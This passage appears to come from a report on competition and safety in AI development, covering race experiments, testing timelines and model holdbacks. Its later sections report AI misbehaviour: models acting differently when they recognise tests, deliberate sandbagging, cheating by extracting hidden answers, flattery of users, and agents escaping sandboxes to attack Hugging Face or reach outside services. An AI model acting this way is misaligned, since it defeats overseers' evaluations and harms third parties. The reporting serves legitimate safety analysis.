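Fernández Domingos and Han found that players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, they had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent, where a winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. They also found that players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, had no clear effect on how they raced, though they had expected one.

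A third group, added to the experiment with a maximum risk of 10 percent, played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The averages suggest a modest difference from the other two groups, but the difference is no longer statistically clear once the analysis accounts for how each race unfolded. The third group also played later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others.

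These results suggest that clearer information about danger may not slow a race by itself. Players saw their exact risk on the screen in every round, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no visible difference. The result for the gambles suggests that putting cautious people in charge may not be enough to slow a race either. But losing a few pounds in an experiment is a poor stand-in for a catastrophe, and choices between small gambles don't measure how strongly someone believes that AI could kill people.

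The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after their main predictions had failed. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes, so these need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The clearest finding is that players responded to each other. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Some of this may come from pairs who were reckless throughout. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate is less than half as large and falls just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a leader's visible decision to be careful or cut corners makes rivals somewhat more likely to do the same. That is roughly what Amodei expects from the race to the top, although players in the game saw every move immediately.

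Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe, a longer lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A lead may therefore help a careful company stay careful without making a company that got ahead by cutting corners more careful. A careful leader should also expect the most reckless behaviour from those behind it, much as in the "Subversion" outcome, where the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses.

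People who opened with an Unsafe move were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe later. Early habits may last, in which case a developer that plans to become careful only near the end of the race may find it hard to change. Or the people who opened with Unsafe may already have been more reckless than the others.

Pham and colleagues calculate that the human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. Extra Unsafe moves are the only way to get ahead in this game, so the winners had to play Unsafe more, and the gap is no evidence that real leaders are reckless. It does show the disadvantage a cautious leader faces if safety slows development and nothing else makes up for it.

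### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, also gave the game to seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how some of the models responded to the level of risk, alongside the results for people and the theoretical prediction for a population whose players copy successful strategies.

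| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The models had no common strategy. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sudden switch that the theory predicts, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied more than any single model did. They showed all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fit just two.

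In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players grew, although Armstrong's model suggests they would. This is a weak test, because there were only ten races for each combination of OpenAI model, number of players and level of risk.

None of this is strong evidence about how companies behave. A model can name a valid move without understanding the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The larger models may do better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

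The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Five of the seven played under a range of personas, and switching from the most cautious persona to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, willingness to take risks was barely related to how they played. These experiments therefore measure how particular models react to particular prompts, and executives deciding whether to delay a release are in a very different position.

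### Races to publish in structural biology

Structural biology offers better evidence, because some of its researchers had less reason to race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of these structures. It records how well each structure fits the experimental data, so they could measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

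Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They used facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already been written about it, to estimate how much attention each structure would attract. Then they compared "high-potential" structures, at the 90th percentile of estimated attention, with "low-potential" ones at the 10th.

The important proteins drew more competition. Rival teams were racing to solve about 6 percent of the low-potential structures and about 10 percent of the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

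Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, in case important proteins were simply harder to solve, but this reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. A more convincing check used the structures, about a fifth of the total, that came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map a wide range of proteins. These teams had little need to publish first, and only 19 percent of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83 percent for other scientists.

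Competing scientists and the public structural-genomics groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but a gap opened as the proteins became more important. Between low- and high-potential structures, competing scientists sped up by more than four months relative to the structural-genomics groups, and the quality of their work fell by 0.4 standard deviations more. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. They consider the estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

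The same senior scientists also did work about 0.5 standard deviations worse on their high-potential projects than on their other ones, so careless people choosing popular topics cannot fully explain the result. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, varying how competitive a project seemed. Their answers again indicated faster work and fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. If AI developers are similar, hiring careful staff will not fully protect a company from the effects of racing.

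Scientists rushed even though the reward for coming first was moderate. An earlier paper by Hill and Stein, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although they received less attention.

Later teams solved many of the rushed structures again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, more than it would have cost the first teams to slow down. By contrast, a disaster with advanced AI might leave nobody able to redo the work.

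The structural-genomics groups show that careful researchers can survive alongside racing ones, but they were not cautious leaders in the sense that matters for AI. They tended to work on less studied proteins, and only 3 percent of their structures were in a race, compared with 8 percent for everybody else. Their funding did not depend on coming first, so they look more like the cautious public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model than like a company that has to win customers.

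### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, suffered serious consequences for mishandling a safety failure. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car wrongly registered a side-on collision and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her along.

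Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators or journalists. Later that month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless cars, judging them unsafe and alleging that the company had misrepresented safety data. The order did not apply to Waymo, the city's other operator, owned by Google's parent company (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*). Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise then paused its driverless service in every market and that its chief executive and other senior managers resigned.

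Cruise never recovered its position. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). For over a year after the pause, GM executives kept promising that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024, in Fortune), but in December 2024 GM stopped funding them. Cruise was also fined $500,000 for lying about the crash, according to a headline carried with AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), but losing its permission to operate must have cost far more.

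This is close to what a defender of cautious companies would hope for. The regulator acted against Cruise alone, and its competitor could keep its cars on the road. Cruise therefore lost its place in the race through carelessness, whereas in the game an Unsafe move always brought a player closer to winning.

The case is limited as evidence, though, because the two companies differed in many ways besides their attitude to safety, and Waymo had a very rich owner. General Motors did not blame the crash when it withdrew, citing instead growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (Fortune, 2024). The crash probably contributed, since it had kept Cruise off the road while competition grew, but nobody can say whether General Motors would have stayed in without it.

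It is also unclear whether racing made Cruise careless. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), a law firm hired by Cruise found no intentional deception and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions, which might show whether there was pressure to expand quickly.

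### Aviation

Airlines compete hard, yet the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million, according to Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Anyone who works in the system can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts pool the reports to look for hazards before they cause an accident. Competitors learn from one another's near misses, and a company can admit a problem without giving its rivals an advantage.

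Civilian aviation took a long time to become safe. Higgins (2025) notes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began. The industry gained much of its knowledge from those accidents, each of which was terrible but left the rest of the world able to investigate and improve.

Aviation's experience with AI suggests that strict safety requirements can hold back a whole industry, including its careful firms. In a 2020 Fortune article, Will Hunt, then a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that without better regulation, only a handful of companies, such as the air traffic control provider NATS, would keep trying to develop AI for safety-critical industries. Useful applications would stay technically feasible but "always a few years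 away". He wanted business leaders to worry less about regulation slowing progress and to help develop smart rules that would speed it up.

In Hunt's account, companies hold back because they can't easily show that a new system is safe enough, which is almost the reverse of a race to the bottom. A careful company loses little by waiting if its rivals can't launch either. But Hunt was writing about industries where safety standards already governed what companies could sell. His argument does not show that competition alone would produce such standards, and he thought the few companies still trying to launch new systems might face a higher risk of accidents.

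### Which conditions hold for AI

AI currently resembles structural biology in that coming second is still rewarded. The top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands often, and the companies that lose it keep selling their models. Structural biologists cut corners under those conditions, so AI developers may do the same. If one company's advantage began to compound, which Karnofsky thinks is possible, the race would look more like the game with a single large prize, and the pressure to cut corners would probably increase.

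Frontier developers see much less of each other's behaviour than the players did. They can study a rival's released models and whatever it publishes about its tests, but they may never learn which checks it skipped. This makes it harder for developers to copy each other's caution, and easier for a company to skip a check without rivals responding. Developers also lack an agreed measure of careful work like the one in the Protein Data Bank. Even after a crash on a public street in San Francisco, Cruise kept an important part of what happened from regulators for a time.

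Cruise's penalty depended on a visible accident, a clear culprit and an authority that could suspend one company while its competitor kept operating. Some AI failures could meet those conditions. If a model leaks customers' data or gives dangerous advice, people can often trace the harm to its maker and switch to another company. In such cases, a careful developer might well gain from its reputation, as Amodei's theory suggests.

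A misaligned model that behaves well in tests would be much harder to catch, and there might be no unmistakable sign of trouble until it caused a catastrophe. Learning from accidents, as aviation does, would then come too late, and customers might have no unharmed competitor to turn to.

No frontier developer has the protection that the structural-genomics groups had, since each depends on customers, investors or a parent company. General Motors funded Cruise through more than a year without a driverless service, but stopped once expansion looked too expensive. A cautious AI company's backers could lose patience in the same way. Customers may pay the company for being reliable, but they have less reason to pay for months spent ruling out a disaster that nobody has seen.

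## How long models are tested before release

Testing before release is one of the few safety precautions whose timing outsiders can check. They can count the days between testers getting a model and its launch, and see whether the developer published a system card, which reports what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. If competition leads developers to cut safety work, testing periods should have become shorter as the race got closer.

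### From six months to a week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, reports that testers had about six months. Individual testers spent much less time than that working on the model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reports that Lauren Kahn, a researcher on conflict whom OpenAI invited to try an early version, spent about 10 hours testing it directly, mostly on a version without safety training.

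OpenAI tested GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, much faster. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the company's leaders had set the launch date, and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of catastrophic-risk tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests had begun, according to the Post's story (carried by the Sun Journal). The tests took one week, and a member of the team responsible told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). Another source said, "We basically failed at the process" (Windows Central). OpenAI's spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

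In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the shorter schedule had become normal. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people from OpenAI's staff and outside testing groups said they now had "just days" for work that would once have been given several months. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made the process more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

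These accounts come mostly from anonymous people who each saw part of the process. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Still, the two newspapers found similar complaints a year apart, and OpenAI accepted in its response to the second report that testing took less time.

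### Launches without a system card

Several models came out in 2025 with no safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card, its name for a short system card, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the launch, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

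Because the document came out late, people were using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could see what the developer had checked. The delay does not prove that the testing was late or poor. But a company that can label its own release "experimental" can decide for itself when it owes the public an explanation.

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long system cards on launch day, though the cards were not always complete. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests.

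A system card can also report a weakness that did not stop the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards in place.

### What outside testers got

The record of outside testing with the clearest dates comes from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own and takes no payment for its evaluations. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. It had 10 business days for two Anthropic models launched in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

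| Model and launch | Tester | Time before launch | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and invited experts | About six months | Early versions, including one without safety training |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own team | About one week for catastrophic risks | A new set of tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Access for tests of capability, not alignment |
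| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Not stated | The final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Visible reasoning, plus 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access for five tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before launch | An early snapshot |

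The first two rows describe a company's own testing and the others describe one outside group's access, so the table does not show a single steady decline. OpenAI's testing shrank sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but outsiders began to publish sooner. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's GPT-4o report as published in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. METR's GPT-5 report came out on launch day.

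Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful competitor, gave METR about half as much time to test each of its September models as OpenAI had given it for GPT-5. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR based its judgment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on that information and supplemented it with its own tests. A tester who relies on the developer's information needs less time but must trust the developer more.

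Anthropic and OpenAI each had some control over what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries, although METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for its outside assessors that give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

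The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has had deeper access than most testers. In 2025 Anthropic gave it models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and changed some of its defences in response to the findings. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the model's system card includes the institute's work on alignment.

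There is less of a record of how other developers test their models. Of the 15 entries on METR's list, 12 are partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Mythos models, and a company missing from it may have used other testers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that talk most about catastrophic risk, seem more open to outside testing, but this evidence doesn't show that they test for longer.

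### The federal window

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 that summer only to users the White House had approved, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6*.

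The government framework allows up to 30 days for testing, twice what METR had with Anthropic's September models, and government testers can use classified information that a non-profit does not have. If every developer waited the same length of time, none would lose its place by waiting. But the framework sets no minimum, and taking part is formally voluntary. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 30 days the government uses, or whether its findings have ever led to changes in a model.

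### Whether faster tests miss more

OpenAI has a reasonable case that testing can be faster without being worse. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Human testers working 10 hours each could not cover that many tasks, and a company that has built such a test can run it on every new version.

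Automated tests check only for faults that somebody has already thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became so agreeable that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its launch checks had not included a test for this problem. Running the same tests for longer would not have helped, though acting on the expert testers' concerns might have.

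The most direct evidence that time matters comes from GPT-4. One of its testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would miss similar capabilities unless today's tools find them faster. This is a single anonymous account of a much older model, so it can't settle the question, but there is some reason to expect slow discoveries in newer models too. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points to problems that are hard to bring out in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps memories between sessions.

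Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that in 43 percent of them the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes what the model does. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers told it to try, could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. Running more audits would give a more precise measure of how a model behaves when it suspects an audit, but the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

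METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement and relied partly on scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond other models.

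Earlier that month, METR had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR (2026) could not set a limit without building harder tasks. More time with the model would have helped only if METR had used it to build them. The lack of good tests is now at least as serious a problem as limited testing time.

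No clear public case connects a serious harm to a shortened testing schedule, though the most worrying failures might leave no such trace.

### How much of this rivals caused

The evidence that competition caused the shorter schedules is weaker than the headlines imply. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like a deliberate attempt to launch first. But the Post's sources blamed a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and a company might set a date to please customers or investors even if it had no rival. One tester who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 thought OpenAI wanted to release its models faster because there was more demand for them. Separating these motives would require knowing how the company chose its dates and whether it moved them when it learned of a competitor's plans.

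Some changes in testing probably have little to do with rivals. Automation saves time, and a small update needs less scrutiny than a new kind of model. Anthropic refused to share Mythos 5.1 with the British institute while it was limiting the model to selected American organisations, which suggests that security or politics mattered more than speed.

The pace of the field makes long tests expensive whatever a company's motives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues and rivals release at once, a developer that tests a finished model for t months launches it against models whose horizons have grown by a factor of

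2^(t / 3.6)

Rivals' horizons would grow by about 9 percent during two weeks of testing and about 21 percent during 30 days. They would more than triple during six months, the time OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, so a six-month test of the first would have ended long after the third went on sale.

This sum exaggerates the loss in one respect, because a company can train its next model while it tests the last one. A long test therefore delays sales more than research, unlike the slowdowns in the mathematical models. A careful company with patient investors could test each model for months and still have internal systems as advanced as its rivals'.

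### Use inside the company

A misaligned model could do harm inside the company developing it long before customers can use it. Anthropic's engineers used Mythos 5.2 for large software migrations before prerelease testing had finished, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's data to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. Between February and September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. By late September, most staff had a snapshot labelled "Model 4", while the model METR had labelled "Model 3" had not yet been released to the public.

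Anthropic and OpenAI both have some checks before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its review process for internal deployment. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which exposed weaknesses in how it ran training and tests, OpenAI tightened its controls, which delayed internal use. Astra had to pass alignment tests that could block it, then go through a period of restricted use, before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with leading staff at both companies, say that internal safeguards have often not been in place.

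Testing can itself be dangerous. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A longer test in a badly isolated environment would give the model more time to escape.

Under annawang's proposal, developers would have to wait before using a new model for anything except safety testing. A legislature would set the same wait for every developer, which would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could continue training during the wait. If a company's researchers depend on its newest model, the wait would slow their work as well as delay the launch.

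## Models and training runs held back, and what became of the lead

A few times, a company has kept a finished model from the public for months or stopped training its strongest systems. These episodes come closest to a direct test of whether a developer can hold back and keep its place, because a delay of only two weeks for testing will seldom change which developer is in front.

News stories tend to use "pause" for three kinds of delay, which set a developer back by different amounts. A developer that delays only the public release loses sales, but its staff can keep using the model and start building the next one. If it also keeps the model from its own researchers, they have to work with an older one, which slows them down if AI does much of their work. Delaying training usually sets a developer back the most, because it may delay every later model too.

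### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic explained in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers that month, after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

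Anthropic probably lost a lot of business by holding Claude back, though nobody can say how much. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch, and many people came to use its name to mean AI. Anthropic was a small company and might not have coped with that many users. An early Claude might also have been only a modest success and led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner.

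Anthropic gave up the chance to release a chatbot to the public first, but it may not have had much of a technical lead. ChatGPT ran on an older model than GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude in March 2023 and was generally the stronger of the two. For much of the time that Claude looked better than anything on the market, OpenAI had a better model that it hadn't released. Later estimates of who is ahead can also miss unreleased models.

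Anthropic's decision to hold back its model in 2022 delayed a race by months at most, because ChatGPT's success set one off. Amodei has since argued that a slowdown made little sense even in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By that reasoning, the months gained in 2022 did little for safety research. Anthropic missed the first rush of customers but still reached the frontier later.

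### The four-month wait for Mythos

Anthropic's next long wait came when it had much more to lose. In February 2026 it had the first of what it calls its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at attacking computer systems. In April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into it.

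Anthropic did not make models of this class generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Before that, it gave access only to a few partners that were building defences against such attacks, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei disclosed the February date on 21 October, in a reply to a critic who had attacked Anthropic's whole record. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

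This is the company's own account, but the dates give it some support. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials found that its capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before. If the officials reached that view between mid-June and late July, OpenAI was roughly four to five and a half months behind. A four-month wait would then have used up at least 70 percent of the time in which Anthropic could have sold such a model without a close American competitor.

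The real gap between the two companies was probably shorter, since OpenAI must have had GPT-5.6 for a while before officials assessed it. But a rival can match a model in the abilities that worry a government and still be behind in others.

Export controls also kept Anthropic's models off the market, forcing it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, from 12 June to 1 July by Lawfare's account. The withdrawal came just as Anthropic would have started to recover the sales it had put off by waiting. Any estimate of the cost of its caution based on that summer's revenue would have to separate the effects of the wait from those of the withdrawal.

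The wait did not slow Anthropic's research by four months, because its researchers could build on Mythos while customers could not. According to Brinton's figures, most of the company's staff had stronger models than the public did. Withholding a model may also protect part of a lead, because competitors cannot study its answers or train their own systems on them. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower catches up more slowly when it has less to learn from the leader. The April announcement, however, helped competitors, because they all learned from it that such a model was possible.

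Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions Amodei listed, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of those decisions. He does not say whether the Mythos delay was one of them. A company may, for example, lack the chips to serve a large new model. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to sell Mythos widely in February if it had seen no danger.

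### What defenders gained, and when GLM-5.3 caught up

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let trusted defenders use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000. This was a concrete use of a lead, much like Karnofsky's plan for Magma to patch security holes. But a flaw stays dangerous until it is fixed and users install the fix, so the number found overstates how much safer the software became.

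The head start lasted until late summer. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, claimed that its new model GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos 5 in cyber defence. Citing safety, the company delayed releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone can run it). In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

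Z.ai's delay was short, and by early September anyone could download the weights. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Their main result, reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), was that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

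Those are success rates of 12.2 and 13.7 percent. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the two models performed about equally on this test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a competitor, but it had little reason to exaggerate a rival's performance against its own model, except to strengthen its warning about open weights.

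How long the lead lasted depends on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's abilities (August) | Until the weights were public (by early September) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a Mythos-class model (February) | About 6 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April) | About 4 months | About 5 months |
| Mythos-class models go on general sale (June) | About 2 months | 2 to 3 months |

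Anthropic had a lead of about six months over Z.ai, the nearest Chinese developer, but because of the wait, its model was on general sale for about two months before Z.ai had something comparable in this field. Z.ai still did not overtake Anthropic. GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model from the spring, and in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

The rival model's weak protections are more troubling for safety. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can also leave out the screening and monitoring. Anthropic spent four months on protections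 for its own models, and about three months later attackers could get similar abilities without those protections.

This is close to the outcome in which a careful leader keeps its place and a less careful company builds the same thing soon afterwards. But Blanco, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writes that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The defenders' head start may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. Attackers also seldom reveal which model they used, and a month is a short time.

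### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which went further than delaying a release, but it was reacting to accidents. On 20 July it discovered that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and was attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July while it improved its security and monitoring. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also moved resources towards safety.

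The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It reached a DNS resolver, a service that turns the names of websites into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) carries the company's statement.

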